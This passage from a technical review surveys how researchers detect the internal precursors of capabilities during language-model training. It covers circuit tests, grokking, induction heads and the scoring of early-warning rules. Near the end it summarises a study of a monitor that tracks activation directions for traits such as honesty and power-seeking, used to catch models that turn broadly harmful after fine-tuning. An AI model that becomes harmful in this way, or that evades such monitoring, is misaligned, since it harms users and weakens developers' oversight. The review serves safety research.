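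A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on how strictly the researchers tested it. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that ACDC had selected. A lenient test can therefore overstate a circuit's accuracy by including the effects of parts of the model outside it.

The opposite mistake is to treat two mechanisms as one. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. A circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70. It appeared to explain both tasks, but most of its connections were also in one or both of the circuits found for each task separately.

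They then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different sentence patterns, but they mainly compared which connections the circuits contained. The copying experiment shows that a difference in connections is weak evidence of a different mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's examples gives stronger evidence.

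A weak model might have a working mechanism for one wording of a task and none for another, and a single circuit for the whole test would obscure this difference. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each before looking for circuits. They tried this only on tasks the models could already do.

### When the score falls below chance

Dahiya and Blondin traced the cause of a failure that appears during training. They tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the Mary and John task, and counted an answer as correct if the correct name had the higher logit. Accuracy in all three models started near 50%, fell well below that, and later rose to nearly 100%. The smallest model reached its low point of 31.7% after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling during the dip, so the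 problem wasn't visible in the average loss. The dip also appeared with new names and sentences, and in nine other training runs of the smallest model with a different random seed, starting weights or data order.

The researchers first repeated the replacement at the second "John". In the finished model, this had destroyed the preference for the right name, but at the low point it raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. Random numbers of the same overall size had nearly the same effects, so the replacement worked by removing harmful information, not by supplying the name Alice. The experiment located this information without identifying what it was.

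To identify the source, they replaced the output of each attention head in turn and looked for heads whose replacement shifted the model towards the right name. They fixed a set of these heads before testing it on new names and sentences. In that test, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts with no repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the smallest model and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the larger ones. When they then changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that the heads were copying it.

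The finished models also have heads that lower the repeated name's logit. In each model, the researchers picked the head whose removal did the most damage and followed it back through training. The copying mechanism had formed before the one that corrects it. In the smallest model, the chosen head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later, and 93% at the end of training.

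As a final test, they put the finished head's weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged.

| Parameters | Logit difference at the low point | With the finished head | Accuracy with the finished head | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | 68.7% | 35% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | 89.3% | 68% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | 81.0% | 41% |

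One head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models, but it did not restore the whole ability. Other components also contribute, since the finished models still scored between 78% and 99% without that head.

An evaluator could have found the copying heads while the model was still failing, because the search needed only the failing checkpoint and the right answers. Finding them would have explained the failure but would not have predicted the recovery, because the researchers could identify the correcting head only in the finished model. They do not know why copying develops first. Two GPT-2 models and an OLMo model showed related reversals, but the researchers did not establish that the same two mechanisms caused them.

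Patching worked on these failing models because their logit differences were well away from zero. A score far below chance is evidence of structure. On 200 questions with two options, a score of 32% is about five standard errors below chance. A model that is wrong this reliably must be able to tell the two names apart, and reversing all its answers would raise the score to 68%. However, the structure need not be part of the right mechanism. A crude rule, such as naming whoever appears most often, would get every one of these sentences wrong.

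The smallest model's accuracy must also have passed through 50% as it recovered. At that point the model would have seemed to be guessing, even though copying and correction were both active. Harmful information can be present even when the score is above chance. On a year-completion task, the 410-million-parameter model scored 55% at an early checkpoint, and replacing its activations at the starting year still improved its answers. Evaluators who only test whether a score is significantly above chance would miss the dip as well. They could catch it by also testing for scores significantly below chance, at every checkpoint and for each type of question.

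## Precursors observed during training

After a model has learned a task, researchers can work out how its mechanism operates and then look for the same parts in earlier checkpoints that still failed. They often do this with a progress measure, a quantity that depends on how much of the mechanism is in place, which they calculate at each earlier checkpoint. A progress measure can show how well the unfinished mechanism would do the task by itself, whereas a probe for a quiet feature such as the carry shows only that one intermediate result is readable.

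### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with each epoch covering all of these training pairs once. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

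The weights and activations revealed that the finished network adds by rotating around a circle. It converts each input $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets the frequency. It does the same for $b$. Calling the two angles $A$ and $B$, it then combines them with a formula from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

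and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, two wrong answers would score within 0.2% of the right one. The network used five ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves partly cancel at wrong answers. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

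Removing everything except these five frequencies from the output scores lowered loss by 70%, while removing the five reduced the network's performance to chance.

They turned these two tests into progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss of an earlier checkpoint when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. Removing them greatly increases the loss of a network that relies on the algorithm, but has little effect on one that has memorised the pairs, because memorised information is spread over many frequencies.

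| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The algorithm developed for about 8,000 epochs while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor, because memorised answers were still interfering with it. Weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, eventually removed the memorised answers, because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any form of regularisation it never happened. This is evidence that regularisation drives grokking, but it does not isolate the circuit, since weight decay acts on every weight.

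Nanda and colleagues say that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come. An evaluator at epoch 5,000 also would not have known which frequencies to keep, because the network could have used any five of 56, or about 3.8 million possible sets. The degree to which the weights concentrate on a few frequencies can be measured without knowing the set, but it rose sharply only during cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, and anyone could have calculated it, but it does not show what a network is learning.

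Grokking experiments also repeat a small set of examples thousands of times, unlike the main training of a language model. Barez and colleagues point out that no one has shown the numerical results carry over to language model training.

### Learning which bits matter

A network can also make hidden progress when it never sees the same example twice. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) studied this with a task called sparse parity. Each example is a random list of $n$ numbers that are either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to discover which ones. If it has found only some of them, such as three out of four, it still can't predict the answer better than chance.

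Networks of many designs made no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly learned the task. None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some probably would have if the networks had been searching at random for the right parameters.

The theory explains how training can find the relevant inputs without visible progress. If a neuron's weights all start at 1, it is active when most of its inputs are +1. Training changes the weight for input $x_i$ according to the average of $x_i$ times the right answer over the examples in which the neuron is active. When the right answer is the product of four relevant inputs, multiplying it by one of them leaves a product of three, because each input's square is 1. Multiplying it by an irrelevant input gives a product of five. The product of three correlates more strongly with whether the neuron is active, so the relevant weights get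 a larger push from the first step. With 51 inputs, this push is about 16 times as large as the push on an irrelevant weight. But the larger push is still only about 0.001, and it takes several hundred thousand examples to stand out from random variation.

A second calculation explains why success comes so abruptly. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each containing one relevant input. The weight $w$ of a relevant input grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If $k$ is 4 and they all start at 1, this gives

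$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^3, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}}$$

The weight would become infinite at $t = 0.5$. It takes 75% of that time to double and 99% to reach 10. The relevant weights grow from the start, but the network's answers stay close to chance until those weights stand out from all the others. For this kind of network with many inputs, the error provably stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network succeeds.

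The theory also led to a progress measure that does not require knowing the relevant inputs, the largest change in any weight since training began. This measure grew during the plateau, starting nearly the whole plateau before performance improved, and distinguished real learning from training on random answers. In a language model, however, the weights change as the model learns many things at once, so the measure would not identify a particular capability.

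### Induction heads

In the best-known case in language models, the mechanism did not appear measurably earlier than the capability. The mechanism was induction heads, which are attention heads that complete a repeated "A B" pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much they benefited from earlier text by comparing loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Loss was lower at the 500th token, and the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over a short period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

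Induction heads formed during the same period. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so they could have missed a short lead.

They tested the link by changing when the heads could form. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, for each earlier token. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally requires an extra layer. In the altered architecture, each head blends the keys of neighbouring tokens:

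$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The network learns the proportion $s$. The change let one-layer networks use earlier text. Deeper networks can learn to do this without the change, but with it the ability appeared earlier in training. The ability therefore depended on something the change made easier, and induction heads are the obvious candidate.

In small models without the layers that transform information at each position, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the models' benefit from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. The evidence there is mainly a correlation, so some broader change, such as learning to combine information across layers, could have produced both the heads and the ability. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads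 from fully trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

When a mechanism forms may be predictable in simple cases. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text. They derived this using a modified transformer, and it may not hold for language models, which train on text with far more varied patterns.

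### Attention to grammar

Syntactic attention appeared before the ability it supports. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Some attention heads in BERT learn to connect grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of link, the researchers measured how often the best head attended most to the right word. They compared this with the model's score on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

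Syntactic attention rose abruptly in all three training runs, and the grammar score began to rise steeply afterwards. Both changes occurred during a single sharp drop in loss spanning 20,000–30,000 steps, so the first would have given only short warning of the second. Both rises remained with continuous metrics.

To test whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

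Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss on missing words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses this attention and a negative one encourages it. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
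| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Continuous suppression of syntactic attention prevented the steep rise in the grammar score, although the model still did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The effect of temporary suppression depended on its length. Brief suppression made syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly, while longer suppression delayed and weakened it. After still longer suppression, syntactic attention no longer rose abruptly. Chen and colleagues suggest that brief suppression lets the model learn other useful patterns first.

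This is good evidence that grammar depends on attention between linked words, but the penalty also makes it harder to use information from those words for any other purpose, which may explain part of the lower score. Encouraging this syntactic attention did not improve the final grammar score, and the amount of it did not correlate with performance across runs with different seeds. An evaluator could have treated its appearance as a warning that grammatical ability might follow, but could not have used the amount to predict how strong that ability would be.

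### Recall circuits

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a longer gap between the precursor and the capability. They trained 44-million-parameter language models on short biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. They then tested the models on new wordings of the same facts, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

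The models quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Their loss then plateaued at the level expected from predictions based on these frequencies alone. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, such predictions would give the right one a probability of 0.5%. The models began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

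During the plateau, the models increasingly attended to the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, the researchers saved checkpoints of one model and trained new models from scratch, each forced to use the attention patterns of one checkpoint. The new models learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and a model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau.

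This intervention shows that learning was slow because these attention patterns were missing. Without them, training cannot easily connect an error about somebody's birthplace to that person's name. The patterns also formed over most of the plateau, which is the longest lead among these language-model examples as a share of the training before success. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because attention at first moved away from the names and towards words that show which attribute comes next. A researcher who took two early measurements could therefore have concluded that the model was moving away from the ability.

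The recall circuit contains none of the facts. Someone who detected it could expect the model to start learning facts about the people in its training text, but would have to examine that text to know which ones. The filtered biology networks posed the same difficulty.

### Tracking features nobody chose in advance

Researchers can also search for changes without first understanding a mechanism. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked tens of thousands of features across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A feature here is a direction in the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun or the topic of computing.

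A direction can change during training, so it is hard to tell whether two checkpoints contain the same feature. The researchers solved this with a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of all the checkpoints from one shared list of features. For checkpoint $\theta$ and token $x$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}$$

The activity $f_i(x)$ of feature $i$ is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction $d_i^{\theta}$ and constant $b^{\theta}$. Training the crosscoder shrinks the direction almost to zero in checkpoints that do not contain the feature, so the length of the direction shows when the feature forms and how strong it is.

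Some features existed in the untrained models, but most began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models were mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. In the larger model, features for the previous token arose between about 1,000 and 5,000 steps, and most induction features arose between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because an induction head needs information about the previous token. More complex features generally reached full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explained about 10% of the variation in timing. Feature directions from before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those from after it, so a probe trained on an early checkpoint could fail later even if the feature survived.

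Ge and colleagues linked some features to simple abilities, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features marking the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. These experiments show which features a checkpoint uses, but not whether an early feature caused the later ability to develop.

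An evaluator partway through a training run could not reproduce this analysis exactly, because the crosscoder learned its features from early and late checkpoints together, and the researchers ranked those features by their average contribution over the whole run. A feature that is faint at step 5,000 may be recognisable only because the crosscoder was also trained on later checkpoints, where the feature is fully developed.

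According to Barez and colleagues, other studies find a similar order, in which models learn surface patterns before more abstract or cross-lingual features. They also describe a 2026 method by Kangaslahti and colleagues that groups examples whose losses fall in similar ways during training. It finds concepts that a model learns abruptly even though its average loss shows no sudden change. The method detects a concept only as the model learns it, but this could still warn researchers that the model may later learn a harder task that depends on that concept.

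#### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how freely a trained network's weights can change without increasing the loss, and it does not require a list of features. It is defined using the region of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the trained network's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If a network had one weight $w$ and its loss were $w^2$, the region's width would be proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ would be 1/2. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near zero and gives a $\lambda$ of 1/4. A lower coefficient means that the weights can change more freely, and the solution is simpler in that sense.

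Barez and colleagues report that the estimated coefficient changes at the same time as known stages in the development of small transformers. Wang and colleagues calculated it for each attention head of a two-layer model. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, and differences between the curves led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit that recognises common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. Being able to find unknown circuits is an advantage over measures based on a known mechanism, but the calculation takes a lot of compute and has worked at this level of detail only in toy models. A change in the coefficient does not identify the new ability, and researchers have so far matched such changes to known events only after training.

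### The problem of hindsight

One objection to this evidence is that the researchers already knew what the model would learn. Some measures depend on that knowledge more than others. Restricted loss requires frequencies from the same run's finished network, and the recall experiment requires attention patterns from a model that has already learned the task. By contrast, anyone with grammatically labelled sentences could measure syntactic attention during training, and the weight-movement measure requires only the starting weights. Hindsight helped the researchers choose these last two measures but isn't needed to calculate them. An evaluator would still have to know which of many possible measures to track.

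Experiments that altered training show that some precursors affect whether or when an ability develops, even if researchers identified them in hindsight. Blocking syntactic attention prevented the usual rise in grammatical ability, and supplying finished attention patterns removed the plateau in learning facts. The plateaus in parity learning and grokking also show that a model can change internally while its loss stays flat.

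A precursor can also change or lose its importance after the ability appears. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise individual tasks in their weights. They also cite work in which the general mechanism for a task stayed the same across checkpoints while the components involved kept changing. An evaluator who followed one attention head could mistake its decline for the loss of the whole mechanism.

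The choice of cases is harder to correct for, because researchers who work backwards from an acquired ability have little reason to count similar structures that led nowhere. Biderman and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Neurons that respond to only one category of image looked like useful building blocks, but later experiments showed that they could damage performance and were left over from an early stage of training.

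## How well precursors predict a capability

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by fixing a warning rule before they see how a training run ends. They then apply it both to runs in which the capability appears and to runs in which it never does, so that structures that never develop into the capability count against the rule.

### Scoring a forecast

Howe sets out what such a test needs. The researcher first defines the event, the capability's arrival, as reaching a fixed level of performance. The rule uses only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm per run. The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event does not count, and a run that reaches the event without an alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free runs in which the rule raises an alarm. The forecast should also give a range of steps for the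 event, and a 90% range should contain the event in about 90% of new runs.

If a precursor triggers an alarm but the capability doesn't appear during the run, the alarm may not be false, because the capability might have appeared with more training. The cleanest test uses blocked runs as negative controls. In these runs, the researcher makes the capability impossible, for example by removing the training data it needs, so any alarm must be false.

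False alarms matter most when few of the watched capabilities will emerge. Suppose a developer watches for 100 capabilities and 5 of them will appear in the next model. A system that detects 80% of those and raises false alarms for 10% of the others gives 4 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones on average. The share of its warnings that are right is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

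Perfect detection would raise the share of warnings that are correct from 30% to only 34%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. Even at 30%, a warning is worth acting on if being caught unprepared would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as having to respond.

The false-alarm rate must also refer to whole runs, because every checkpoint gives the rule another chance to raise a false alarm.

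### Forecasting induction

Howe applied this test to induction, the ability to complete a repeated pair of tokens, by training 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers, were trained on text with many repeated pairs, and differed only in their random seed. All 30 learned induction. Howe prevented the other 15 from learning it by removing the repetition (ten runs) or by using a single layer (five runs).

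The event was a copying advantage of 2 nats, meaning that repetition made the right token about seven times as probable. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Such a head is the first half of the induction mechanism, so there was good reason to expect it to form first.

The alarms came in almost the same order as the runs learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before the event. A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation, even though its median lead was only 50 steps and Howe chose its threshold knowing the results. Because that rule mostly detected induction as it arrived, a high correlation is not enough to show that a rule gives any warning. The models' early, partial copying was almost uncorrelated with when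 they learned induction (−0.03).

Howe used half of the 30 runs to set a forecast range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and induction arrived within that range in all 15 of the others. A forecast based only on the earlier results could have put induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range almost six times as wide. But the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, so there was little variation for the rule to explain.

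Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new runs with different settings.

| Test | Events inside the forecast range | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, other seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The fixed range still worked after these changes because they barely affected how long the models took to learn. But halving the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of texts per step made it 2.35 times as long. In both cases, a range of 825 to 1,125 steps would have predicted the event far too early.

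The gap between the alarm and the event did stay roughly proportional to the total time. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the event, and never before 74% or after 90%. Howe used this to make a new rule, that the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and tested it blind at another learning rate. All five events fell inside the range. Five successes are weak evidence, since a rule that worked only 55% of the time would produce them one time in twenty.

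The new rule is also much less precise. In the original runs, a typical alarm came at about step 5,500, and from that alarm the rule predicts that induction will appear between steps 6,100 and 7,500. This window is nearly as wide as the range in which all 30 runs learned induction. The rule is useful mainly when the settings have changed and nobody knows how long learning will take.

### A language that triggers false alarms

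In the first artificial language, attending to the previous token helped only with completing repeated pairs. Contrary to Howe's prediction, models trained without repetition never formed the previous-token head, so they could not produce a false alarm.

Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition. The head now formed in every model, including ten in which Howe had blocked induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten. The head was still a component of induction, but these ten models had learned it for another purpose. Large language models probably reuse many components for different purposes, so evaluators should expect the same problem with them.

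Partial copying was also unreliable by itself, briefly raising false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. Howe had specified in advance a combined rule that required both the head and partial copying at the same checkpoint. This rule raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other runs, it perfectly predicted the order in which they developed induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The rule seems to work because the head shows that one component exists, while partial copying shows that the model has begun to use it for the right task.

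The combined rule raised no false alarms in Howe's 33 blocked runs. By the usual bound of three divided by the number of trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. In the example with 100 watched capabilities, most of a system's warnings would be false at that rate, even if it never missed a capability. All 33 runs concern induction, so they do not show how often a similar rule for another capability would fail.

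### Forecasts that failed

Howe also tested warning rules on 466 runs of grokking, the delayed generalisation of networks that have memorised their training examples, with less encouraging results. One rule combined several measurements, including the overall size of the weights, and gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds. When Howe changed the training to keep the weights at a fixed size, the median lead fell to zero. The measurements that had helped the rule avoid false alarms were no longer useful after this change.

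A simpler probe for the structure the network was learning still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the same change, but it was more prone to false alarms. On some arithmetic tasks, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks showed before generalising. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic did not work for image recognition, nor vice versa.

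The most impressive early result was a lead of 34,200 steps from a probe that needed no labelled answers, but the probe failed on new runs. It had mostly detected which runs Howe had altered, and the alterations also affected when the networks generalised. Without the new runs and blocked runs, this probe would have looked like the best forecaster in the study.

The successes are more believable because Howe recorded the predictions before producing the data and published these failures too. However, the record is in Howe's own public repository, not with a third party, and Howe ran the whole programme alone on one graphics card.

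Public checkpoints of larger models give some support. In Pythia models, the previous-token score had risen to about ten times its starting level after 1.07 billion tokens, while induction was still almost absent. Induction had formed by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. In OLMo 2, the previous-token head had formed by 1 billion tokens and induction had not, but the next checkpoint Howe could use was at 21 billion. The order therefore holds outside the small models, but the checkpoints are too far apart to measure how much earlier the head forms than induction.

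### Forecasting from training settings

A developer may be able to predict when induction will form without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens needed is approximately

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per training step and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a developer could measure the timing on a small, cheap model first.

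Predicted and observed timings correlated at 0.986, but this appears to include the runs used to fit the formula. The settings also covered such a wide range that a forecast could be off by a factor of two without lowering the correlation much. For Pythia's settings, the formula puts the event at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found almost no induction at 1.07 billion. Part of the difference may arise because Aoyama and colleagues date the event from when the attention score begins to rise.

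They also studied whether induction heads form at all. In 60 small models, they varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. The heads failed to form when either value was too low, and reliability mattered more than frequency. A developer could therefore use the training text and settings to forecast whether this capability will appear and roughly when. The formula's prediction is the same for every seed, so it cannot predict the differences between runs that Howe's alarm predicted. But those differences were small in Howe's experiment, and a developer might learn more from the settings than from the precursor.

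### Forecasting grokking

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to use the first 400 steps of a network's training loss to predict whether it would later generalise. They measured how strongly the loss oscillated under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and compared this with accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. The two measures looked similar when mapped across these combinations. If the pattern is reliable, it would save a lot of computing, because one of their networks needed about 7,000 steps to generalise. But the similarity doesn't provide a threshold for predicting grokking, and high learning rates could also increase the oscillations without producing it.

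Other signals come from the spread of a network's activations. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues measured whether the variation was spread evenly over many directions or concentrated in a few. They divided the variance into shares $p_k$ along $d$ perpendicular directions and calculated

$$H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log d}$$

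This spectral entropy is 1 when the variation is spread evenly across directions and 0 when it all lies in one direction. In all ten networks learning modular addition, it dropped before generalisation, with an average lead of 1,020 steps out of 14,360.

They also used its distance from a critical value to predict the time remaining, fitting the formula on nine networks and testing it on the tenth. The average error was about 3% for forecasts made just before the event, when little time remained. The error first fell below 20% about 12,000 steps before the event, but by then guessing the average time from the other nine networks could also have come within 20% for some runs. The 95% range for a single run was about 6,000 steps in either direction. In a different type of network, the entropy fell but the network never generalised, so a fall in entropy can be a false alarm.

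Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signals in four settings. According to Howe, they reported no lead times, calibrated ranges or false-alarm rates, and did not compare the signals with simpler rules.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measured how much a network's weights depend on the order in which it learns from two batches of examples. This dependence rose before generalisation in all 15 networks that learned to track nested brackets and in 11 of the 12 that learned to turn commands into actions. The remaining network gave no usable warning. At low learning rates, the signal came after as little as 3% of the time to generalisation, which leaves plenty of time to respond but gives little indication of when generalisation will happen. Xu's formula cannot predict that time, because it calculates the lead from the time of generalisation,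 which an evaluator would not yet know. A second signal, based on how much of the weight change lay along one direction, came before generalisation on the brackets but after it on the commands.

### A monitor in larger models

The most thorough scoring of precursors in models with several billion parameters is for a change in behaviour rather than a capability. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice. They tracked the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven directions, which represent traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They then trained a program to estimate the rate of harmful answers from how the activations moved along these directions.

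On three datasets not used to build the monitor, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 4 of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the harmful behaviour crossed the researchers' threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other 4. The monitor could remove the need to test behaviour at every checkpoint, but it gave hardly any advance notice. Nghiem and colleagues warn that it may need recalibration if the architecture, training method or length of training changes.

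### How alike training runs are

Anyone who forecasts from earlier runs assumes that the next run will develop similarly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most runs followed the same course. Models of every size began to perform better than chance at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and the amount of grammatical information that probes could read from them rose at similar times.

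Models that differed only in their seed reached similar average accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. An evaluator could therefore forecast a model's average accuracy well and still be wrong about which questions it will answer. Baherwani and colleagues also found that particular abilities appeared at very different times across these same runs.

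Two of the ten largest models also went wrong, with sudden jumps in loss and poor final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each run's weights as a sequence of five states, and in these two runs the sequence became abnormal long before performance fell. The complete sequences explained 99% of the variation in final scores among the ten models, but with only two bad runs, this mostly means that the method could tell those two from the other eight. Reliable prediction required at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the researchers could recognise the early abnormality once they knew which runs had failed, but could not yet use it to forecast failure.

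### What stands in the way for large models

In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge that prospective forecasting of safety-relevant capabilities "remains underdeveloped". Howe's results are consistent with this, since they show that a precursor can predict when one well-understood ability will appear in small models, and Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the largest ones. The emergence law is also a forecast, but it extrapolates from weaker models to stronger ones instead of predicting when an ability will appear during a training run.

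For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows the precursor. Researchers understood the two parts of induction years before Howe used one of them as a warning sign. No one has a comparable account of how a model finds software flaws or plans an experiment. Watching many possible signals is a poor substitute. If each of 100 irrelevant signals has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%.

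Developers also train each large model only once, so they cannot measure how much the timing varies between seeds. This matters most near the size at which a capability first becomes possible, where Zhao and colleagues found that identical training set-ups could succeed or fail by luck. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that takes less compute, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times with different seeds or data orders. This would show how much the outcome can still vary from that point. However, all the continuations share the same early training, so they would not show whether luck during that period had already decided the outcome.

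The third obstacle is blocked runs, and Howe considers building a library of them the most practical next step. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology networks, which have 6.9 billion parameters, are close to being blocked runs. An evaluator could test for a proposed precursor of hazardous knowledge in these networks and discard it if it appeared. The ability to read a technical passage, for example, would appear in them and be discarded. But showing that a precursor's false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 blocked runs without a false alarm, which is far too many to train at that size. Developers would have to do most of this testing on small models and assume that the rate also holds for larger ones.

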